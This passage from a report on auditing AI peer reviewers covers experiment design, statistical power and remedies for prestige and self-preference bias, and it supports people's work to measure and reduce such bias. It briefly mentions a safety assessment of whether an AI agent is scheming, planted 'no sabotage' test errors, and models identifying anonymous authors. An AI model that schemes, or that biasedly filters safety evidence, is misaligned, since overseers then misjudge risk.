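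Safety research looks similar to the other subfields in this respect, but each subfield had only 12 papers, and none of the 16 institutions was an AI company. Zhao and colleagues did rank companies, placing Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta's FAIR in the same tier as the world's top ten universities. They used that ranking only to analyse human reviews, so anyone who wants to know how an AI reviewer treats a paper from Anthropic will have to run the test.

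A reasonable design would use 100 papers, six author lines and five reviews of each version, which makes 3,000 reviews per model. AAAI's system cost less than $1 per paper, so at that rate the 3,000 reviews would cost under $3,000.

### Choosing the papers

A model may have seen a paper during training, along with its real authors and the conference's decision. Alharbi avoided this by using submissions to a conference whose deadline fell after both models' training data ended. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used models with a knowledge cutoff before 2026 in their rewriting experiment. Those models could not have seen ICLR's January 2026 decisions, but they could still have seen papers that were already online.

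Zhao and colleagues argue that such memories do not distort an audit because they affect every version of a paper equally. This is true if the memory adds the same amount to each version's score. But a model that recognises a paper from Anthropic may ignore a line that credits it to someone else, and the audit would then underestimate the bias. Testing with recent papers reduces this risk, and testing with unpublished drafts reduces it further. If the reviewer can search the web, the tester should block access to the original paper.

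Most of the papers should be close to the reviewer's own acceptance threshold, where a small shift in score can change the decision. The tester can find them with a pilot round of anonymous reviews, but should then discard those scores and collect new ones for the experiment. Some papers will have scored near the threshold by chance, and their scores will move away from it in the next round regardless of the names on them. A smaller group of clearly strong and clearly weak papers would show how the reviewer behaves across an ordinary queue.

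Each paper must also be one that any of the named authors could plausibly have written. An independent researcher can test a small open model but can't report on the training of an unreleased one. Leaving out research that only a large laboratory could do keeps the comparison fair, but the audit then can't show how the reviewer treats it.

A paper's text may reveal its source, so Alharbi removed the acknowledgements and reference lists as well as the authors' names, and cropped page headers that named the conference. A reviewer might criticize the lack of references, but they are missing from every version.

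Comparing the AI's scores with human ones also requires giving the AI the versions of the papers that the human reviewers read. Alharbi found that the public PDF of a rejected ICLR 2026 paper is the version the reviewers read, but that of an accepted paper is the final version, which the authors could revise after review. An AI given the public PDFs would therefore be judging improved versions of the accepted papers. A search of the Internet Archive recovered the original versions of only 16 accepted papers.

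### Choosing the author lines

| Author line | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows the score under blinding |
| "Record 4172" | Placebo, which shows the effect of adding any line at all |
| Anthropic or Google DeepMind | Major AI laboratory |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government institute |
| Bridgewater State or Savannah State University | Little-known university |
| Independent researcher | No institution |

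The placebo matters because adding any author line can change a decision, as it did for many papers in the ICLR 2025 audit. Popov's second experiment used a similar label, a filename ending in "_v2". If "Record 4172" moves the score as much as "Anthropic" does, the reviewer is probably reacting to the extra text rather than the laboratory.

The four lines that name a source should rotate the same invented personal names, so that only the affiliation differs. The universities should be real, since Alharbi's invented ones could test only how the reviewer responds to unfamiliar names. Using two organisations of each kind where possible would help show whether a result applies to AI laboratories in general or just one company. If the reviewer's own developer is among them, the tester should report its result separately.

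A test should give the model the author information as it would appear in real use, whether in a byline, a web address or a filename, because Popov found that the way a label is delivered can change its effect.

A test of an AI agent that chooses which papers to read should ask it to choose between papers instead of scoring them. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that eight models changed 39.2% of their recommendations when only the information about a paper's authority changed. Venue prestige had more influence than the authors' affiliation. The models had only titles and abstracts, so access to the full text might reduce the effect. A version of this test for AI safety research could present the same work as a conference paper, a post on a company's research blog or a LessWrong post.

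### Why more papers beat more repeats

Suppose a tester has each of P papers reviewed R times with one author line and R times with another. For each paper, the tester subtracts the average score under one author line from the average under the other, then averages these differences over all the papers.

Two kinds of variation make the result uncertain. The reviewer gives different scores to identical input, with a standard deviation of s. The author line may also have a larger effect on some papers than on others, and the standard deviation of that effect is t. The average of R reviews has a variance of s²/R, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2s²/R. Adding t² and dividing by the number of papers gives:

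(Standard error)² = t²/P + 2s²/(PR)

Adding papers reduces both terms, while adding repeats reduces only the second. At the usual 5% significance level, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 2.8 standard errors. The table gives that shift in points when t is 0.2.

| Papers | Reviews per version | Detectable shift if s = 0.5 | Detectable shift if s = 1.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
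| 50 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 35 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The first four designs all need 500 reviews per author line, but with a steady reviewer, the 100-paper design can detect a shift half as large as the ten-paper design can. With only ten papers, the smallest detectable shift stays above about 0.18 points no matter how many times the reviews are repeated. With a noisier reviewer, adding papers helps less and the test needs more reviews in total.

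Reviewing 500 papers once each would be slightly better still, but a tester who reviews each version only once cannot tell the reviewer's noise from real differences between papers. It may also be hard to find 500 suitable safety papers.

The values of s in the table are realistic. In the rewriting experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, four of the six reviewers had noise of about 0.5 points, while GLM 4.7 had 0.85 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had 1.24.

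The value of t is much less certain. In Popov's four human-written texts, the document-specific part of a label's effect had a standard deviation of 0.06 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.09 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.22 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the effects of two labels are independent, the standard deviation of their difference is about 1.4 times as large, which puts t between 0.08 and 0.31.

However, the effect of Claude's name compared with its rivals' names varied far more in Sonnet's scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across the four texts. If t were that large, 100 papers with five repeats each could detect only shifts of about 0.19 points or more. A pilot with 20 papers would give a rough estimate of both s and t before the tester chooses a design.

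Popov planned his first experiment with a formula that included the reviewer's noise but not the variation between documents, so he scored just four texts 152 times under each label. His second experiment used 90 texts and 12 repeats. It produced 25,920 scores for $47.66, though each score was a single number for writing quality, not a full review. The PNAS audit by Howell and colleagues used ten papers, so like Popov's first experiment it is limited by having few texts.

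Both versions in a comparison should come from the same paper. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends such paired comparisons for testing language models. Suppose the papers' average scores have a standard deviation of one point. A tester who put the laboratory's name on one set of 100 papers and "independent researcher" on another set could detect only shifts of about 0.41 points or more, about four times the smallest shift detectable with paired versions.

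### Fixing the analysis in advance

A tester with six author lines and several scores per review can nearly always find a significant difference somewhere. For example, Chae and colleagues found that one label raised scores for novelty and lowered them for feasibility. Before collecting any reviews, the tester should name one main comparison, such as a major AI laboratory versus an independent researcher, and one main outcome, such as the overall score. If the tester gave five comparisons equal status, they would need a stricter significance threshold, which would raise the smallest detectable shift from 0.10 to about 0.13 points.

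For *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), the research team registered its plan before any member had examined data from ICLR 2026, so it could not have adjusted its definitions to produce the result. Across 5,486 borderline submissions, the team found a 2.8-percentage-point difference in human decisions associated with institutional prestige (p = 0.033). The same test on pooled data from 2019 to 2025 had given p = 0.27. The study can't show that prestige caused the difference, because the team observed real affiliations rather than assigning them.

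Repeated reviews of one paper are not independent evidence, so the margin of error has to be calculated with each paper as a unit. One way is to randomly resample the papers with replacement, keeping each paper's reviews together, and recalculate the result thousands of times. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. A result that seems to be two standard errors from zero would then be only 0.8 to 1.2 away. *evalci* (2026) describes a standalone Python library for paired and clustered statistical comparisons like these.

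*A Calibrated Instrument* also describes three checks that would suit an audit of reviewers:

- **Null test.** The tester splits the anonymous reviews of each paper into two random groups and compares them. A significant difference would suggest a fault in the analysis, though about one such test in 20 will show one by chance.
- **Positive control.** The tester tells the reviewer to give weight to the author's affiliation. If the audit can't detect this deliberate bias, its failure to find a natural one means little.
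- **Equivalence bound.** The tester decides in advance how small a shift would be unimportant. The audit can then report that the bias is below that size, which is a stronger statement than "not significant".

If s is 0.5, t is 0.2 and the reviewer has no bias, an audit of 100 papers would need about seven reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of showing that the bias is within 0.1 points of zero.

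Repeating the whole audit on another day would also be useful. When Zhao and colleagues tested the same prompt and input in two separate analyses, the average gap between high- and low-reputation authors was 0.32 points in one and 0.18 in the other. Both gaps indicate bias, but a forecast based on the first would be almost twice as large as one based on the second.

### Measuring scrutiny as well as scores

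A reviewer could give a famous laboratory a higher score and still check its work just as carefully. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found a similar pattern when models judged proposed answers to questions. The models rated an answer 0.10 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labeled as their own rather than another model's, but they corrected every wrong answer under both labels. With no missed errors, the test could not show that either label made the models more careful. Harder errors might have revealed a difference.

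An audit of safety research should therefore include some papers with planted errors that the reviewer catches only some of the time. As in Alharbi's test, each error should contradict something else in the paper. A review should count as catching the error only if it identifies both where the error is and what is wrong. For example, the tester might change the abstract to report no sabotage while leaving three cases in a results table, or change the methods so that a lie detector trains on its test examples.

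If the real reviewer gives no score, as at AAAI, the tester can count favourable and unfavourable comments. In the rewriting experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the share of favourable comments correlated with the overall rating at 0.81, so it captures much of the same information.

### From a shift in score to a change in decisions

The most direct measure of harm is the number of decisions that the author line changes, but noise changes decisions too. When Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed native-sounding and non-native versions of 504 papers, it accepted only the native version for 11.1% of papers and only the non-native version for 10.9%. The decisions differed for more than a fifth of the papers, but with almost no consistent preference for either version. The tester should therefore subtract the changes in one direction from those in the other.

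An organisation can also estimate the effect from the shift in score. The calculations from here on use a hypothetical reviewer. Suppose two groups of papers are equally good and the reviewer's scores are normally distributed in each, but the author line raises one group's scores by 0.1 standard deviations. The organisation sets its bar so that a fixed share of the other group passes.

| Share of the other group that passes | Share of the favoured group that passes | Ratio |
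|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33.6% | 1.12 |
| 5% | 6.1% | 1.22 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.30 |

In the middle row, the bar is 1.645 standard deviations above the other group's average but only 1.545 above the favoured group's, so 6.1% of the favoured group's papers pass if scores are normally distributed. The ratio of the two groups' pass rates is larger when the bar is higher, so a small bias matters more for choosing a few key papers than for removing weak ones. However, the bias lets more extra papers through when the bar is lower.

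To use this table, the organisation has to divide the shift in points by the standard deviation of the scores it ranks. If the standard deviation is one point, a 0.1-point shift is 0.1 standard deviations. If the reviewer compresses its scores to a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the same shift is a third of a standard deviation, and 9.5% of the favoured group clears the 5% bar.

In the *LLM-REVal* simulations, Li and colleagues found that small gaps in score could accompany large gaps in acceptance. AI-written papers scored 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than matched human-written ones, but their acceptance rates were 9 to 24 percentage points higher. The two kinds of paper may have differed in quality, so the results show how much a small score gap can matter, but not how much of the gap was due to bias.

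An organisation can also decide how large a difference it would tolerate and work out the size of test it needs. Suppose it accepts 30% of papers and wants the acceptance rates of equally good groups to differ by no more than two percentage points. Bias could then shift scores by at most about 0.06 standard deviations. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, showing that an unbiased reviewer meets this limit would take about 200 papers, with 15 reviews of each version. An organisation that can't run a test this large should not promise so small a difference.

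### When a small bias matters

When the number of places is fixed, any place gained by one group is lost by another, so Zhao and colleagues describe the effect of reputation as a transfer from less established authors to more established ones. Suppose 1,000 papers from major laboratories and 1,000 equally good papers from independent researchers compete for 100 places. An unbiased reviewer would give each group 50. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the laboratories' favor would give them about 55 and the independent researchers 45.

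The average quality of the selected papers would barely change. If the scores are otherwise accurate, about five papers just below the fair bar replace five just above it, and each replacement is about 0.05 standard deviations worse. This lowers the average across all 100 places by about 0.0025 standard deviations. An organisation that cares only about average quality would do better to improve the reviewer's ability to find errors.

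The five displaced authors might reasonably disagree, and the bias also matters for safety assessments. In the earlier example, ten reassuring papers shared a theory with a 10% chance of being false, which left the probability that an AI agent was scheming at about 9%. If one of those papers had been reassuring without relying on the theory, the probability would have been about 5%. If it had instead found signs of scheming, it could have overturned the conclusion. A biased reviewer could do real damage by removing that one paper, even if it was no better than its replacement.

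Bias can also build up when work has to pass several reviews. Suppose an AI reviewer first chooses papers for a reading list, then chooses some of those for a summary, and finally picks the ones that inform a safety assessment. At each stage, 30% of the independent researchers' papers pass, compared with 33.6% of the laboratories'. Starting with 1,000 papers from each group:

Independent researchers: 1,000 × 0.30³ = 27 papers

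Laboratories: 1,000 × 0.336³ ≈ 38 papers

A 12% advantage at each stage leaves the laboratories with 40% more papers at the end. This assumes that each stage produces fresh scores and that a paper's chance of passing doesn't depend on how well it did before. If the organisation reused the first set of scores, the author line would not add a new advantage at each stage. If each success made the reviewer more favourable to the laboratories alone, so that their advantage grew from 0.1 to 0.2 and then 0.3 standard deviations, about 51 of their papers would survive.

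### How much several reviews are worth

Collecting more reviews can't remove a preference that they all share, and it reduces other errors less when those errors are correlated. If n reviews have equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation r, the reviews are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, by the formula given earlier for AI judges.

Ten reviews with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent reviews (10/5.5). A hundred would be worth 1.98, and no number would be worth more than two.

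A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but one model could plausibly produce it. Suppose the model makes the same error each time it reviews a given paper, that this error varies across papers with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that each review adds random noise with the same standard deviation. Half of the error variance is then common to all its reviews of a paper. Averaging ten reviews would reduce the typical error only from 0.71 to 0.52 points, compared with 0.22 if the errors were independent.

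To estimate the real correlation, the organisation needs some papers whose quality it can judge in another way, for example through planted errors or careful expert review. Agreement between AI reviews is not enough, because the reviews may share the same mistake.

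## Blinding and other ways to reduce the bias

Blinding is the best place to start because removing names takes almost no effort and stops an AI reviewer from responding to them directly. But current models can often infer who wrote a paper from its content, and blinding doesn't reduce a preference for confident writing. The remedies for those problems are less well tested.

### Removing the names

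An AI reviewer without web access has only its training and the text in its prompt, so a program can remove the status cues from the prompt before the review begins. For their rewriting experiment, Macharla Vasu and colleagues converted each PDF to text and deleted the author names, affiliations and conference watermark. For a post on a laboratory's website, the program would also need to delete the web address and any filename that mentions the laboratory.

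An organisation should blind every paper or none. GPT-4o-mini rejected anonymous papers slightly more often than signed ones, so a queue containing both could put the anonymous ones at a disadvantage. An applicant's record may be real evidence in a grant proposal, so a funder can score the plan blind and then consider the record, using written criteria.

Blinding hides more useful information when it extends to acknowledgements and reference lists, which Alharbi also removed. A reviewer needs the references to judge whether the authors have overlooked earlier work, and the acknowledgements may disclose that a company paid for a safety test of its own model. One compromise is to keep the references, reword phrases such as "our earlier work", and have someone outside the review check for conflicts of interest.

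A reviewer that searches the web, as AAAI's could, may find a version of the paper that names its authors. A separate program could do the search and pass on the related work without names, leaving out the paper under review.

### Recognising the author from the text

GPT-4o-mini could name who wrote six of the ten PNAS papers that Howell and colleagues used. The papers were published after the model's training cutoff, but their titles and authors were already in the training data through preprints and news coverage. The team altered the titles and abstracts, then checked that the model could no longer name any of the authors.

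Newer models can often identify who wrote a paper published after their training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 120 language-processing papers from October 2026, with no web access and no list of possible authors. Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one co-author of 46% of the papers. Self-citations helped, but it still named one for 42% of the papers without self-citations. Deleting the reference list would therefore leave many authors identifiable, which is another reason to keep the list.

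The research itself seems to reveal much about who wrote it. In a smaller test with 34 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 saw only a title and abstract and had to name two researchers who work on the problem. At least one of the two was an author 53% of the time. When Opus saw the full text and was asked directly who wrote it, it succeeded 76% of the time. Across the 120 papers, Opus's success rate fell only from 35% to 31% after Gemini 4 Argon paraphrased them to hide their authors' style.

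An older model can do something similar when choosing from a short list. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B a title, an abstract and five names: the true author and four other researchers who work on similar topics. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. Twenty graduate researchers did so 11% of the time. This is worse than guessing, so the human test may have been flawed, and the comparison with people is unreliable.

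AI safety papers are probably harder to blind than most. The field is small, so the list of plausible authors is short. Even a long list makes identification easier. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the names of 3,672 ICML reviewers, its success at identifying the writers of anonymous reviews rose from 55% to 76%. A safety paper may also be identifiable because it uses a method associated with one group, describes a company's unreleased model, or has circulated as a public draft. A reviewer biased towards a laboratory needs to guess only the laboratory, which is easier than guessing a person.

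If an AI agent wrote the report, its prose may also reveal which company made the agent. Opus 5.5 identified the developer of 98% of the stories, news articles and opinion pieces that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models had written. Calling a company's system "Model A" throughout a paper would hide some clues, but the reviewer could no longer check the claims against other information about that system.

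Blinding also fails most often for the authors who benefit most from their names. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified about 60% of texts by writers they rated as very familiar, and at most 4% of texts by writers they did not know. If a famous name adds 0.5 points to a paper's score and the reviewer recognises 60% of famous authors, blinding would still leave those authors with an average advantage of up to 0.3 points.

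The true figure could be much lower, because these experiments asked the models to name the author, and a model that can do this when asked may not do it while reviewing. However, some evidence suggests that recognising well-known writers takes little reasoning. When Fable 5.2 identified the writers of Reddit comments, more reasoning greatly improved its results for slightly familiar users, but the model named about 90% of the most familiar users at every level of reasoning effort.

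An organisation can check for leaks by asking the reviewer, in a separate request, to guess who wrote each paper and rate its confidence in the guess. When Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25%, its guess was right 87% of the time. Using a model that can identify fewer authors would also help. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash identified only 5% of the ICML reviewers, but a model with less knowledge of a field may be worse at judging papers in that field.

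### Instructions to ignore status

Telling a reviewer to disregard the author's status is easy, but it does not reliably reduce the bias. Howell and colleagues cite one study in which fairness instructions often reduced an LLM's bias only superficially and failed in realistic settings, and another in which the bias persisted under several prompting strategies. A strict prompt also failed to remove the preference for bold claims in the rewriting experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues.

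Instructions can also have unexpected effects. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to give weight to linguistic style, the instruction seemed to weaken its preference for confident writing. Without the instruction, Sonnet scored the confident version higher for 36% of papers and the cautious version higher for 4%. With it, those figures were 27% and 7%.

A fairness instruction might also hide a preference that soft ratings would still reveal, as they did in the ICLR 2025 audit by Macharla Vasu and colleagues. An organisation that adds such an instruction should therefore repeat its audit with the instruction in place, using soft ratings, or averages of many reviews if the model's probabilities aren't available.

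### Rewriting papers in a neutral style

Having an LLM rewrite every paper in the same tone before review might reduce the preference for confident wording. Claude did similar rewriting in the experiment that exposed this bias. It rewrote each paper one section at a time, without seeing the other sections, so that it would not bring in new material. About 80% of the sentences in the confident versions and 72% in the cautious ones were identical to the originals.

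That experiment did not test neutral rewriting as a remedy, and other results suggest that such rewriting could cause problems. The rewrites that Baumann and colleagues tested raised AI scores without any new research and increased the average similarity between papers by 6.5%. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) warns that asking a model to anticipate criticism can change a text's claims before any reviewer sees them, and that an AI evaluator may prefer the changed version. The rewriting prompt should therefore not mention the coming review.

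A neutral rewrite could also delete a hedge that shows a result is fragile. A safer option would be to leave the paper unchanged and have a program list each main claim beside the number of tests, the result and the margin of error. An entry such as "0 cases of sabotage in 200 tests, upper bound 1.5%" looks the same however boldly the author describes it. Organisations can also ask for neutral writing from the start, as Anthropic did for its research agents' mini-papers.

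Rewriting every paper with a single model might also reduce any advantage for text from the reviewer's own model family, because all of the papers would then be in the same model's prose.

### Averaging over swapped identities

An organisation could instead have the AI score each paper under the same set of invented author lines and average the results. Howell and colleagues used this kind of design to measure bias. If each author line adds a fixed amount to any paper's score, then:

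Average score = score without the author effect + average effect of the author lines

The second term is the same for every paper, so it can't change their order. But blinding achieves this with a single review and without giving the reviewer false information. Neither method stops the reviewer from recognising the real author.

Swapping also leaves some of the label effects specific to one document. In Popov's filename experiment, those effects had a standard deviation of 0.22 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. If they were independent, averaging over six labels would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.09.

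Swapping is more useful for finding individual papers whose verdict depends on the author's name. Suppose a reviewer's scores vary by 0.5 points when it reads the same text repeatedly. The organisation would need about 16 reviews under each of two author lines to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect on one paper. At AAAI's cost of less than $1 per review, that is less than $32 per paper. This might be worthwhile for the few papers on which a safety assessment depends, but not for every conference submission.

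### Panels of different models

A panel of models can cancel out a bias only if its members don't share it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges.

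The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Weighting the votes more cleverly recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Many of the sentences were ambiguous even to people, so some of the models' shared "errors" may have been reasonable answers. But Kohli found about the same amount of independent information when the models chose the better of two chatbot answers, so ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole result.

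Choosing dissimilar models helps somewhat. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.8. The larger panel was not always more accurate. Its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time on one dataset, compared with 93.3% for the panel of three, but on another dataset it did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

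Baumann and colleagues found a similar warning sign in reviews of papers, which the evidence above did not cover. The scores of different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. Some of the agreement among AI reviewers could reflect real quality that the human reviewers missed, so the correlations don't measure shared error directly.

A panel of different models is unlikely to reduce prestige bias much, because all nine models in the ICLR 2025 audit favoured stronger institutions.

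Averaging scores from several models can dilute self-preference, because each model may favour a different family. In Popov's experiment, Gemini 4 Argon overrated its own family's writing by 0.55 points. On a panel of three equally weighted judges, that bias would add only about 0.18 points to the average. An organisation that knows which model wrote a report can also leave models from the same family off the panel.

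### Asking questions with checkable answers

Reputation and tone can influence an overall score much more easily than the answer to a specific question, such as "Does the figure in the abstract match the results table?" In Alharbi's experiment, asking for such checks nearly doubled the share of planted errors that the models caught, although they still missed most. Human reviewers may do no better. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews found a planted flaw.

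Authors can learn to satisfy a checklist without improving the research. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, tried an LLM assistant for its submission checklist in 2024, and Baumann and colleagues report that it was helpful but open to gaming. Authors can claim to meet any requirement, so an AI reviewer should check code and data where possible.

Full checks take a lot of work, so an organisation has to choose where to use them. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking a factual claim against evidence when a panel accepts it but the panel's members may well share an error. A safety team could apply the same rule to reassuring results, since wrongly accepting one may be more dangerous than wrongly doubting one.

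The reviewer could also predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet, such as a replication on another model. The Brier score is a standard way to grade such predictions:

Brier score = (predicted probability − outcome)²

A reviewer that predicts whether results will hold up can be scored by the squared difference between the probability it gives and the outcome, which is 1 if the result holds up and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose 60% of a famous laboratory's results hold up, but the reviewer gives each of them an 80% chance. Its average score would be 0.28, but it would have been 0.24 if the reviewer had given each a 60% chance. Comparing the scores of predictions made with and without the authors' names would show whether the names contain useful information or only mislead the reviewer.

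Replications need computing power, and outsiders usually can't repeat an experiment on an unreleased model. Much of safety research is also hard to check this way. Bowkis and colleagues point out that even automated red teaming, in which AI systems search for another model's bad behaviour, involves judgements about which behaviours to look for and how to interpret them. Researchers hope to supervise such work by splitting it into parts that are easier to check, but Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods don't combine correlated evidence well.

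### People who see the AI's verdict

Many organisations leave the final decision to a person. How much this helps depends on how far the person follows the AI. If an AI reviewer gives a famous author's paper an extra 0.5 points and the person moves 30% of the way from their own score to the AI's, 0.15 points of the AI's bias will end up in the person's final score.

Real conferences offer only indirect evidence about how much people follow AI reviewers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an analysis of ICLR in which AI-assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers and increased the chance of acceptance by 3.1%. Reviews written entirely by AI give much higher scores. In the sample Baumann and colleagues tested, a GPT reviewer averaged 7.3 and a Claude reviewer 6.1, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers.

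Reviewers who use AI therefore seem to keep most of its leniency out of their scores. But as Sharma and colleagues note, a reviewer may accept, modify or ignore the AI's suggestions, and the finished review doesn't show which. Some may have corrected the AI's score, while others may never have asked for one. The ICML 2026 experiment can't distinguish these cases either, because even its permissive policy prohibited reviewers from letting an LLM judge the paper.

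People may also be worse at correcting an AI reviewer's prestige bias than its general leniency, because many of them share the bias. Someone who can see a famous name may find the AI's high score reasonable. To test this directly, researchers could give decision-makers the same anonymous paper with one of two AI reviews, written after the AI saw either a famous author's name or an unknown author's. Any consistent difference in their decisions would be bias they had adopted from the AI.

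Some precautions take little effort. The decision-maker can read the paper without the authors' names and record a score before seeing the AI's review. The AI can also list specific problems without giving a score or recommendation, as AAAI's did, so that the decision-maker can check the problems without being able to copy the AI's score.

| Remedy | Bias it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
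|---|---|---|
| Removing names and affiliations | Prestige | Strong when the model can't recognise the author |
| Removing references and acknowledgements | Prestige, by making recognition harder | Weak, since models still recognise many authors |
| Instructions to ignore status | Prestige | Weak and mostly discouraging |
| Neutral rewriting | Confident wording, perhaps self-preference | Indirect, with clear risks |
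| Swapped identities | Prestige effects that are similar for every paper | Sound in theory, but so far mainly a way to measure bias |
| Mixed-model panels | Self-preference, but not a bias that all the models share | Moderate, mostly from tasks other than paper review |
| Checkable questions | Prestige and confident wording | Moderate for finding errors, indirect for reducing bias |
| A human final decision | Mistakes that the person can recognise | Indirect and mixed |
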